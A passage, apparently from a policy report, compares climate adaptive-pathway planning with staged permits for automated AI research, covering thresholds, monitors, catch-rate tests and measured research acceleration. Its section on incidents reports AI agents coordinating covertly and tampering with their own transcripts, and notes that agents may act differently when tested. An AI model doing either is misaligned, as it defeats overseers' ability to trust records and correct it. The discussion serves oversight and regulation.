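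Even so, the Dutch programme is less exact than the textbook version. Its published maps group measures into the short, medium and long term, a style that Haasnoot and colleagues associate with limited quantitative information. They report that planners often struggle to set thresholds because people disagree about how much risk is acceptable, or cannot define it precisely. In work on the Dutch programme, Pieter Bloemen and others suggest agreeing on the order of the measures first and leaving the thresholds ambiguous. This is a sensible way to get a plan adopted, but it makes the plan harder to enforce, because nobody can prove that an authority has ignored a threshold it never fixed. Haasnoot and colleagues praise the programme's institutions and its effect on how participants think, but describe no case in which a signal led the Dutch to switch pathways.

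New Zealand put adaptive pathways at the centre of its national guidance on coastal hazards in 2017. The guidance explains how to design early warning signals, triggers and thresholds, and planners there have used games to teach the method to councils. The method has spread widely. But *Dynamic adaptive pathways planning for adaptation* (2025), which reviews a decade of this work, opens by acknowledging that although people have information about the likely impacts, concrete action ahead of them is "elusive". A symposium on the same decade of practice concluded that governance and funding barriers still needed urgent attention, and that local councils would have to share governance with one another and with central government (Resilience Challenge).

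Hawke's Bay, on the east coast of the North Island, shows both problems. Three councils and local Māori groups began a joint strategy in 2014 for the eroding coast between Clifton and Tangoio. In 2018 community panels agreed on recommended pathways for the most exposed stretches, with a sequence of actions covering the next century. No council had a clear duty to carry out the first action, and the councils then spent years settling which of them should pay for the works and take charge of them.

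Haasnoot and colleagues give three reasons why so few pathways are fully implemented. Most planning law and planning documents are static, so a sequence of conditional actions does not fit into them easily. Decision makers are reluctant to leave developers unsure what rules will apply. And developers want profits soon, while the politicians who approve their projects face elections in a few years. A survey of 13 Australian projects also found that councils were often unclear about who was responsible and what the legal and financial consequences would be.

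American water managers met a different obstacle in the courts. US law allows agencies to write adaptive plans, but judges have rejected some because they did not specify how the agency would meet its legal duties. When an agency leaves later steps open to stay flexible, a judge may treat those steps as missing.

### Do pathways excuse delay?

Critics can argue that officials who do not want to spend money can look responsible by adopting a pathway and monitoring some indicators, while leaving the hard decision and its cost to their successors. London fits this description fairly well, since 14 years after the plan was published nobody has chosen a replacement for the barrier or found the money for one. The relief on the Eyre Peninsula is open to the same suspicion, because people who learn that they need not act yet may also stop preparing.

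Defenders can answer that authorities put off expensive flood defences long before anyone drew a pathway map. A catastrophic flood in 1953 created pressure for a Thames barrier, but planners did not choose the site until the late 1960s, builders started in 1974, and the barrier began operating in 1982, 29 years after the flood. A pathway at least gives the postponed decision a date, and the Environment Agency brought that date forward by ten years when it found it had allowed too little time. Waiting also helped London, because if the government had committed in 2012 to one of the two favoured options, it would have done so before learning that the others were nearly as good.

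This is a good answer to the charge that pathways cause delay, but it is less convincing on whether they end it. Planners who put off a decision count on having the means to act later, and flood plain residents do not always believe those means will be there. When officials in New Zealand used adaptive pathways to plan flood management for the Hutt River, they showed residents that decisions could be made in sequence. The residents instead asked for managed retreat in the near term, to make room for the river. They pointed out that money was available then and might not be later, and that acting early would spare the affected households years of uncertainty.

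When planners value keeping an option open, they usually don't allow for the chance that nobody will pay for it when the time comes. For London, that chance has probably grown as the estimated price of a new barrier has more than doubled. If ministers accept the officials' new dates, bring the 2040 decision forward and provide funding, the plan will have produced the kind of costly action its defenders promise. If they keep the 2040 date and wait for the next full review, critics will have their strongest example so far of an adaptive plan failing to produce such action.

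## Dividing the permission into stages

The Thames plan was easy to divide into steps because a wall and a barrier are separate objects, and anyone can see whether each has been built. Automated AI research has no such objects, so a regulator first has to decide what its permission applies to. The regulator could license kinds of research activity, require a degree of human supervision, cap the share of computing power that goes to research, or limit how fast capabilities may grow, but a determined company could get round any of these.

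### What the permission attaches to

A list of permitted activities is the easiest rule to write into law. Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* ("When AI starts to build itself", 2026), a Chinese newspaper commentary, sets out a list with five tiers. In this scheme, ordinary help with research needs no extra limits. Agents that optimise towards a fixed goal must run in isolation and keep logs. Once agents propose hypotheses and change a model's structure, the developer must restrict the agents' resources and submit to outside tests. Agents that do most of the research need a special licence and continuous audit. The scheme in principle forbids unsupervised development of full self-improvement.

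But one piece of work can fit several descriptions. The same commentary mentions AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that applied one search method to data-centre scheduling, chip design and AI training. A company could register a system like that as a scheduling tool and then use it to improve its models, or split a restricted project into parts that each look routine. Huxiu's scheme partly guards against this with four "gates", one of which stops a system from judging whether its own proposed changes worked.

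Supervision bears more directly on people's fear that nobody will understand the research or be able to stop it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) separates the research work from the review of that work and from decisions, such as which questions to pursue and whether to start a costly training run. Companies have handed some of these over to AI much more than others. At Anthropic, agents do at least large chunks of the job in more than 90% of research and development work. They lead 26% of it, up from under 1% in February 2026, but people still make the most consequential decisions.

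A company can satisfy a supervision rule by having someone approve work without reading it. It has a strong temptation to do so, because Claude's sessions at Anthropic spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. People already read only about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts that Anthropic's automated monitors flag each week. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that those 50 represent about 0.0001% of agent activity or less.

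A single grade for a whole company would also hide differences between tasks. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), a technical report on an open AI model, nine of the model's developers rated how autonomously AI worked in 11 kinds of development task. They put deployment engineering at level 4 of 5, where AI plans and carries out the work within objectives that people set, but model architecture design only at level 2. They concluded that autonomy is better described task by task.

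An advantage of limiting computing power is that inspectors can count chips. The AI Futures Project has proposed minimum shares of computing power for particular uses. In its example, at least 70% goes to customers and at least 25% to published safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that would normally use 50% of its computing power for capability research and whose research speed rises with the square root of the computing power used. Cutting that share to 5% would therefore reduce research to √0.1, or about a third, of its normal speed. But Gan also assumes that total computing power doubles every six months, so after about 20 months 5% of the total would be as much as 50% was at the start.

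Better AI speeds up research as well. In a similar model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a company that always uses half its computing power for capability research takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The first half of that progress takes 15 months and the second about three. An inspector who checked only the share of computing power would have seen 50% throughout. The model's parameters are mostly forecasters' judgements, but whenever better AI is also better at research, progress can speed up while the share stays constant.

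Companies can also relabel computing power. Agents doing research run on the same chips as agents serving customers, and a company could route its own research through a friendly customer's account. Some projects are hard to label even for an honest company, since a better way of supervising strong models may also make those models more useful. Gan notes that a regulator enforcing minimum shares would have to observe how the company classifies its computing.

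The remaining choice is to limit speed itself. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider capping how much capabilities can increase within a given period, as one possible requirement for continued development, but they do not propose a number or a way to measure the increase. A speed limit is politically attractive because people who expect automation to stall can accept a rule they think will never constrain anyone. Gan also cites some theoretical support, a result by Koh and Sanguanmoo that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee across different ways of learning about a technology's dangers.

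However, a company usually learns how capable a model is by testing it after it has been built. The company could delay the tests, or develop several improvements separately and combine them after an inspection. A general speed limit also does not control the order in which capabilities arrive. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) raises the possibility that automation brings offensive capabilities before the defences against them, and this could happen even when progress is slow.

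The AI Futures Project also suggests slowing the feedback loop by letting companies use only older models for AI research, nine months old in its example. An inspector would only need to know which model was doing the work. A company could weaken the rule by training the old model on a newer model's output.

The stages of a permission are probably best defined by which decisions agents may take without a named person's approval. A regulator can list the decisions that still need approval, and an auditor can ask who approved each one. Compute budgets and a speed limit can apply within each stage. If staff start approving work without reading it, research may speed up until it reaches the speed limit. The listed decisions still need a person's approval even if the company relabels its computing power.

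### Thresholds already on paper

A regulator could start from the two thresholds and four safeguards that Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) report in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*. These came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries.

A developer crosses Threshold One when AI agents automate most of its internal research and engineering. The test is whether going without agents would cost it more productivity than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. By then, it should have two safeguards:

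- Its staff should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how its systems are trained, tested and shown to be safe. They should not rely on AI to assess that evidence without a compelling reason to trust it.
- It should have tools that detect agents seriously misusing computing power, for example by starting an unauthorised training run. The tools must work even if the agents try to defeat them.

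Threshold Two is the point at which agents can rapidly reach catastrophic capabilities with little computing power and little human help. Clymer and colleagues define each part. "Rapidly" means within about a year. Catastrophic capabilities could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. "Little" computing power is less than 100 times what leading developers use for training, and "little" help is a handful of people with generic technical skills. Two more safeguards should be ready by then:

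- The developer should quickly tell its home government about any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges from AI-accelerated research.
- It should be able to stop outsiders, employees and the AI systems themselves from stealing its critical software.

The leading companies may well have crossed Threshold One. According to Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday in November 2026. But no company will lay off half its researchers to test this, so in practice each company would estimate for itself whether it had crossed the threshold. Clymer and colleagues offer no metric for Threshold Two, because they think the necessary evidence is hard to specify in advance. They describe both thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action".

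They estimate that most of the safety practices take more than two years to prepare. A regulator that waited until Threshold Two to require protection against theft might get it two years too late, so it should make that protection a condition of an earlier stage.

In August 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American nonprofit, began a project on recursive self-improvement with an $875,000 grant from the Future of Life Institute. Recursive self-improvement is IST's name for the feedback loop in which better AI builds better AI. IST (2026) reported at the time that there was no agreement on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. Its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* aims to identify thresholds for these responses and set out how they should escalate. *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, by the research director,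 Jackson, asks how to distinguish recursive self-improvement from routine AI development and which configurations need stronger safeguards.

That line will be hard to draw. IST expects self-improvement to come through many small gains that compound, with no single breakthrough. This favors using several stages, because a regulator that sets only one threshold has no fallback if it is in the wrong place.

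### Moving resources instead of stopping work

The if-then proposal from the Institute for Progress gives more detail on what should happen after a company crosses a threshold. The government would first specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, and how much of them is too much. Once a company passed that point, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff to other work. Some would go to wider use of existing AI, such as customer service and new applications. The rest would go to making further automation safer, by improving the models or by making society more resilient to them.

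This would cost a company much less than a shutdown, because its chips would keep earning money, so a low threshold would be easier to accept. The Institute for Progress adds that under such a system AI could still improve much faster than it does today. The institute does not think the present level of automation justifies using the system. For now, it wants the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write guidelines covering risk thresholds, required levels of human oversight, and how to divide resources between capability research and safety techniques.

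The proposal is weak at the point of decision because crossing a threshold would only trigger "consideration" of moving resources, so officials could still do nothing. A permission would also have to list where the freed resources may go. Otherwise they could go to other models, as most of them did when OpenAI restricted Astra.

The Institute for Progress also gives five criteria for early policy. It should:

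1. target only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
2. slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks prove unlikely;
4. avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries;
5. avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused.

A staged permission can meet the first three if its early stages are light. The last two are harder to meet. A country that adopts it alone may handicap its own companies, and any office that can withhold permission can favour some companies over others. Chan and colleagues give the example of a government that slows research at every company except one it prefers. Publishing the conditions for each stage in advance would leave officials less room to do this, though they would still have to judge whether a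 company had met them.

### A four-stage example

The four-stage permission below is an example written for this report. No authority has adopted it, and the numbers are only illustrative. It extends the earlier example of a permission that depends on the share of dangerous actions caught in tests.

| Stage | What agents may do | Required safeguards | Failure threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Supervised assistance | Write code and run experiments that a person has specified; a person checks each result | Logs that agents cannot edit; isolated test environments | Reviewers catch under 90% of dangerous actions |
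| 2. Delegated projects | Plan and run a project on a question that people chose, within a compute budget | Stage 1 safeguards; alarms for unauthorised computing; staff who can explain how the company trains and tests each model | Reviewers and monitors catch under 95%, or miss an unauthorised training run for a day |
| 3. Agent-led programmes | Choose questions and divide computing power within one field; people approve large training runs, deployments and changes to monitoring | Stage 2 safeguards; protection against well-funded thieves; outside auditors on site | Reviewers and monitors catch under 98%, or capabilities grow faster than the agreed limit |
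| 4. Successor development | Direct the design, training and testing of one successor model; people approve the start of training and the first use | Stage 3 safeguards; independent evaluators; advance notice to the government | Reviewers and monitors catch under 99%, or evaluators cannot explain a large gain in capability |

The required catch rate rises because an agent with more authority can do more damage with each action that goes uncaught. The regulator would set a trigger above each of these percentages to allow lead time. The safeguards from *Bare Minimum Mitigations* appear early for the same reason, with protection against theft already in place at Stage 3.

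The second half of the design sets out how a company moves between stages. A permission lasts for a fixed term, after which the company needs a renewal.

| Stage and term | To move forward | If the stage fails | If nobody renews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 12 months | Six months without a failure; outsiders test the Stage 2 alarms | Agents may suggest code but not run it | Work continues for 90 days, then agents may only suggest code |
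| 2: 6 months | A full term without a failure; Stage 3 safeguards already working | Return to Stage 1 | New projects stop at once and current ones within 14 days; return to Stage 1 |
| 3: 3 months | Two terms without a failure; the regulator approves a plan for one named successor | Return to Stage 2; people choose the questions again | Agents lose control of computing power at once; return to Stage 2 |
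| 4: one successor, 3 months at most | Each further successor needs a new permission | Training stops; return to Stage 2 | Training stops and the company seals the unfinished model; return to Stage 2 |

A company that fails at Stage 4 returns to Stage 2, because its agents have been directing the research and people need to check what they did before letting them choose questions again. This assumes that a company can go back after agents have built a successor, and whether it can is a harder question.

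Meeting the conditions for one stage does not entitle a company to the next. This follows *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026), which sets out stages for extending an AI research system from digital work to physical laboratories. Under that scheme, evidence from one instrument or class of hazard does not authorise progress with another. Each permission here would likewise cover one research programme, so a good record in tidying code would not get a company to Stage 3 for new training methods. The compute budget and speed limit would apply to the whole company, so that it could not avoid them by dividing a large programme into several small ones.

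The terms get shorter because a yearly review could miss everything important. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the second half of the journey takes about three months. Even a three-month term might be too long at that stage, but weekly renewals would overwhelm the regulator and the company's safety staff.

The leading companies already do work that would need at least a Stage 2 permission. At Anthropic, for example, agents lead 26% of research and development, but human review falls far short of checking every result. If the regulator applied the table on the first day, it would have to order companies back to methods they have largely abandoned. It could instead grant a provisional Stage 2 permission with deadlines for adding the missing safeguards. That seems more workable, although it would reward the companies that moved furthest before there were any rules.

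### What happens when nobody decides

Suppose a Stage 3 permission ends on June 30, before the regulator has finished reviewing the evidence. Under continuation by default, the agents keep running the programme on July 1, and the regulator has to find grounds to stop them. Under expiry by default, the agents stop, and the company needs a renewal to restart them.

Making permission expire is the better way to fix the weakness in the climate plans, which let an authority put off a costly decision and leave the old arrangement in place. Expiry also gives companies a reason to produce evidence, because a company with good results will want the regulator to see them quickly. This matters because AI companies hold most of the relevant data, and a company with bad results gains by delaying their release if its permission continues automatically.

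If permission expires unless it is renewed, safe research will sometimes stop because an office is short of staff. Officials could also quietly block a company they disfavour by not processing its application. And renewal can become a formality. A company might start an expensive training run a week before its permission ends, knowing that few officials would want to be responsible for wasting it. The regulator should therefore forbid any run that the company cannot either finish or safely interrupt by the expiry date.

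Gan separates the risk of operating a model, which builds up every month, from the risk of advancing to a stronger one. A pause removes only the risk of advancing, so an expired permission should still allow monitoring and safety research. Gan describes a pause in which all the computing power freed from capability research goes to safety. This would be a sensible default after expiry, provided auditors check that the work really is safety research.

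A limited extension would address most of the remaining objection. If the company files complete evidence on time and every reading is within its limits, a Stage 2 or Stage 3 permission could get one 30-day extension on the same compute budget. If the evidence is late or incomplete, the permission would expire. Stage 1 can have the longer grace period because people still check every result, and an abrupt stop would halt most of a company's programming. Stage 4 should have no extension, because 30 days could be a third of the time between the halfway point and AI that surpasses human scientists.

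## Choosing what to measure

Officials who renew a Stage 3 permission every three months need measurements that they have reason to trust and that can change within that time. Climate planners' experience suggests four tests for such a signpost.

- Relevance: a change in the signpost should mean that the current stage may no longer be adequate.
- Earliness: the signpost should move before the harm does, by at least the lead time. Average river flow did badly on this test in the Dutch simulations.
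- Clarity: people should be able to tell a real change from noise. Extreme floods are too rare for this.
- Resistance to manipulation: the regulated party should find it hard to change the reading without changing the thing it measures. An AI company could lose its permission over a bad reading, and it usually takes the reading itself.

None of the six obvious candidates for automated AI research passes all four tests. The ratings below are judgements.

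| Signpost | Relevant | Early | Clear | Hard to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research done with only high-level supervision | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Share of code written by AI | Weakly | No longer | Yes | No |
| Length of tasks AI completes | Partly | Yes | Less and less | Partly |
| Pace of capability growth | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Lag between internal and public models | Partly | Partly | No | No |
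| Safety incidents | Yes | No | No | No |

### Counting the work that AI does

The share of research that AI completes with only high-level human supervision is close to what the stages regulate. At Anthropic, it rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to company figures cited by Chan and colleagues. A measure that changes this fast can give early warning, but any trigger based on it has to allow for how fast it changes.

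However, the percentage does not show which work AI has taken over. If the 26% consists of bug fixes, it is much less worrying than if it includes designing training methods. Anthropic also decides what counts as high-level supervision, so a manager might move a project out of that category by starting to check its plan once a day. OpenAI publishes a different number, the workdays of agent effort per human workday, and outsiders cannot convert one into the other.

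*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report on CSET's 2025 workshop, proposes some measures that an auditor could check against company logs. These include how often people review each kind of task or intervene in it, and how much computing power goes to experiments designed mainly by AI compared with those designed mainly by people. Both would be harder to manipulate than a single percentage from the company.

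The share of code written by AI is easier to count but less relevant. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code Anthropic merged before February 2025, and more than 80% by May 2026. The share would have been a useful early signpost at the start of 2025, but it can now rise by less than 20 percentage points, no matter how the research changes.

Output per engineer has no such ceiling. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if the new code were as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone would have more than doubled a researcher's effective output under every standard economic model Kwa tried. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. A company can also always produce more lines by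 writing wordier code.

Companies also ask their staff how much AI increases their output. In March 2026, the median answer among 130 Anthropic research employees was that they produced about four times as much with the Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. Anthropic suspected the true figure was somewhat lower. The safety research group Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, wanted to know exactly what employees had been asked and how long they had spent answering.

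The wording matters because speed and value can differ. METR (2026) therefore asked 349 technical workers both how much faster they worked with AI and how much more value they created. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in a fraction of the usual time, yet gain little if the dashboard was never worth building by hand.

A controlled trial is normally better evidence than a survey, and METR tried that too. Its first trial, with data from early 2025, found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20%. It started a larger trial that August, but many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the absence of these developers probably made the measured benefit too small. METR also could not time the work reliably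 when a developer ran several agents at once. A regulator that had chosen this trial as its signpost would have lost a reliable measure just as AI use was growing rapidly.

### Testing what models can do

Tests of models can give earlier warning than company statistics, because a model has to be able to do a task before anyone delegates it to the model. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. METR gives a model tasks, mostly in software, and times how long skilled people take to do each one. The model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time.

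Claude Opus 3 could manage tasks of about four minutes in March 2024. Claude Sonnet 3.7 could manage tasks of an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year after that. Toner and colleagues find task length unusually helpful for forecasting because it has followed a fairly steady trend. But Anthropic puts the recent doubling time at about four months, while the Institute for Progress uses about seven. Over a year, task length would grow eightfold at the faster rate and a little over threefold at the slower one.

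The measure also has an upper limit. METR found that Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, which was near the most METR could measure without new tasks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. This is a dangerous way for a signpost to fail, because the reading levels off while the capability keeps rising. To prevent it, somebody has to keep writing longer tasks, and tasks that take a skilled person a month are expensive to create and grade.

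Most of these tests also use tidy problems with clear answers. Toner and colleagues call work "messy" when the instructions are vague, success is hard to measure, or the job depends on dealing with people. Much of research is messy. They arrange research tasks on a ladder, from engineering up through conducting experiments and proposing ideas to setting strategy. At the start of 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs, which matter most for a Stage 3 permission, where agents choose their own questions.

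Anthropic has since tried to test judgement. It took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had followed an unhelpful direction, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. The best model of November 2025 suggested a better step than the researcher's 51% of the time, and by April 2026 that had risen to 64%. These results do not mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong. Another copy of Claude graded the answers, but a regulator could repeat the test with independent judges. The test would give earlier notice of a move to Stage 3 than counting code would.

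METR has proposed another measure, the "expenditure horizon", which compares what an AI and a human must spend to achieve the same improvement. It has an advantage over time horizons because it includes the cost of experiments. The Decoder reports that early results were underwhelming for AI on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly.

### METR's measurement at Anthropic

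In the example permission, Stage 3 fails if capabilities grow faster than an agreed limit, so somebody has to measure that growth. The usual tool is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It relies on item response theory, a statistical method also used for school exams, to jointly estimate each test's difficulty and each model's ability, so models don't all have to take the same tests. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online explainer, describes Anthropic's own version, AECI, as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To look for acceleration, analysts fit one straight line to the earlier scores and another to the later ones, then divide the later slope by the earlier.

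METR used this index in its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. Between August 12 and October 29, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

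| What METR estimated | Result |
|---|---|
| Growth of AECI scores since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement on well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
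| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80%, very uncertain |

METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to public benchmarks than rivals' models.

The cause of the acceleration matters as much as its size. When Mythos Preview came out ahead of the trend, Todd pointed out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the jump could be a fluke or due to an unusually large training run. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested a model about five times as large. A company can bring progress forward this way, but it cannot keep multiplying its computing power by five. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain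 the acceleration it measured, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year.

Readers have to take much of this on trust because of Anthropic's redactions. The company said it aimed to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models. This is probably the best outside measurement yet of an AI company's pace, but only METR and Anthropic can examine its strongest part.

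A doubling of overall progress also implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If training compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total rate (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). The figure would be exactly 3 if each had contributed half of past progress. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI.

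Better software in turn requires both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power is fixed, output rises with the square root of labour, so doubling or tripling output requires labour to speed up four to nine times. Good ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra's rough estimate for today is about ten times. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12. That figure and METR's 2 can therefore both be right, and a regulator has to state which speed its trigger refers to.

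### A trigger at two

Anthropic's safety framework already contains a trigger of this sort. According to Cotra's summary, the company reaches it if capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much, and AI research automation is a plausible cause.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.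 Anthropic later told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, thinks it already has.

Anthropic may have been sincere, since it also thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But the measurement is too rough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and the company itself decided whether it had reached 2. A regulator could set the trigger at 1.5, the bottom of METR's confidence interval, and treat 2 as the failure threshold. It would also have to fix the benchmarks, comparison period and statistical method in advance, because the choice of analysis alone can move the result from 1.1 to 2.9.

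### Why Epoch AI saw no speed-up

Epoch AI's finding of no recent speed-up as of August 2026 is compatible with METR's result, because the two measurements differ in several ways.

The most important limitation is probably that outside testers mainly see released models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise the old rate of progress. Scores from Anthropic's internal models rule out that interpretation. Adding the most recent scores raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

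METR also measured one company, while Epoch AI follows the whole field. If one of four equal companies doubles its pace and the others don't change, the average pace of all four rises by only 25%, which is easy to miss in noisy data. METR's data also ran about two months longer, and a change in slope is hardest to detect soon after it begins.

Finally, the answer depends on which rate of progress counts as normal. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, compared with a straight line fitted to data from 2023 onwards. The cause seemed to be reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Their scores jumped once and then rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. Anyone who treats that faster rate as normal will report no speed-up in 2026 unless progress accelerates again.

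On balance, the evidence suggests a real acceleration inside Anthropic, but its size is uncertain and the evidence for one in the rest of the industry is weaker. A regulator relying on public benchmarks in August would have had no warning of the acceleration.

### Hidden models and reported incidents

The lag between a company's internal and public models indicates how out of date the public tests are. Toner and colleagues list this lag among the easier indicators to collect. They expect companies to keep their best models to themselves for longer as research automation becomes more important to competition.

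But the size of the lag depends on what people measure. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2. On AECI, a general index, it was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic specialised Model 2 for internal work, which would mean that a general index understates its lead. The gap on research tasks matters most for permitting automated research.

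A long lag can also have a good explanation, such as a company holding back a dangerous model. Tightening the permission whenever the lag grew would give companies a reason to release such models early. The lag is more useful for correcting other measurements. If internal models are four months ahead of the public ones, officials should assume that public test results are at least four months out of date.

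Like flood damage, safety incidents persuade politicians but are rare and come late. A low count may also mean that nobody looked. In the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated over a makeshift message board and, according to Chan and colleagues, tried to tamper with their own transcripts. So a regulator has to consider that agents, as well as companies, may falsify the records. Chan and colleagues also note that recent generations of AI systems have become harder to oversee.

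The catch rate in the example permission gives an earlier signal. Outside testers can plant dangerous actions among an agent's ordinary work and count how many the company's reviewers and monitors find. The company cannot improve this rate by searching less carefully. It can still inflate the rate if it learns which actions are planted, and agents that recognise a test may behave differently in ordinary work. The testers would therefore have to keep changing the method.

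### Who holds the data

The companies hold nearly all these readings. METR has seen more of them than most outsiders. For a risk study described in its *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to give METR access to their most capable internal models and private information on how they used those models.

Companies' voluntary disclosures are patchy, and Toner and colleagues give three reasons. Companies have little incentive to spend money on collecting the data, some of the data would help competitors, and companies may choose figures that support a story they want to tell, for example to attract investors. At present, companies probably favour high automation figures. If a company could lose its permission because of a high figure, it would be tempted to favour low ones instead, and a data series that had looked reliable for years might stop being reliable.

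The Institute for Progress lists information that outsiders lack, including how each company divides its computing power between training, research and customers, how often people review each type of task, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. US federal and state laws require companies to disclose almost none of this publicly. The institute notes that neither California's nor New York's law would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face incident. Chan and colleagues add that outsiders also don't know how companies split research spending between people, experiments and AI labour. Researchers need this information to estimate *r*, the ratio that determines whether the feedback loop speeds up or dies out.

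People who want more transparency disagree about whether to require it. The Institute for Progress wants companies to publish their capability and automation data but opposes requiring this by law. It would limit mandatory public disclosure to risk management. Some former officials at the CSET workshop thought companies were already fairly willing to share information informally. They feared that a strict requirement would put legal departments in charge and make companies more guarded.

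Voluntary disclosure may be enough for research on general trends, but a regulator overseeing a permission needs readings on time, even when they are unfavorable. Because the example permission expires, the regulator could require the readings in each renewal application, even if it has no wider powers to compel disclosure. A Stage 3 renewal application might include a sample of projects for auditors to classify by level of supervision, AECI-style scores for internal models calculated by a fixed method, and the results of the planted-action tests.

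Toner and colleagues also warn that reporting rules written into law can become outdated. The share of code written by AI went from informative to nearly useless in about 15 months, and METR's second productivity trial became unreliable within seven months. The regulator should expect to replace signposts, and should run each new one alongside the old for at least one term. Otherwise a company could switch methods and present the resulting change in its readings as an improvement.

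## Setting triggers when change accelerates

A regulator can set its trigger too late even when its signpost is accurate and up to date. The planners' rule for steady change sets the trigger at the failure threshold minus the rate of change times the lead time. This works only if the rate stays the same until the response is ready.

Take the sea wall that stops meeting its standard at 1.0 m of sea-level rise and takes 30 years to replace. At a steady 10 mm a year, the trigger is 0.70 m. But suppose the sea is rising at 10 mm a year when it reaches 0.70 m, and the rate then goes up by 0.2 mm every year. The sea will pass 1.0 m after 24 years, six years before the new wall is ready. Planners can correct for this with one more term:

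trigger = failure threshold − (rate × lead time) − ½ × (annual increase in the rate) × (lead time)²

The last term is 90 mm here, which lowers the trigger to 0.61 m. This term grows with the square of the lead time, so if planners could build the wall in 15 years, they would need only a quarter of this allowance. They would also have to know how fast the rate will increase, which nobody knows for the Dutch coast.

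### Rapid ice loss and the Dutch plan

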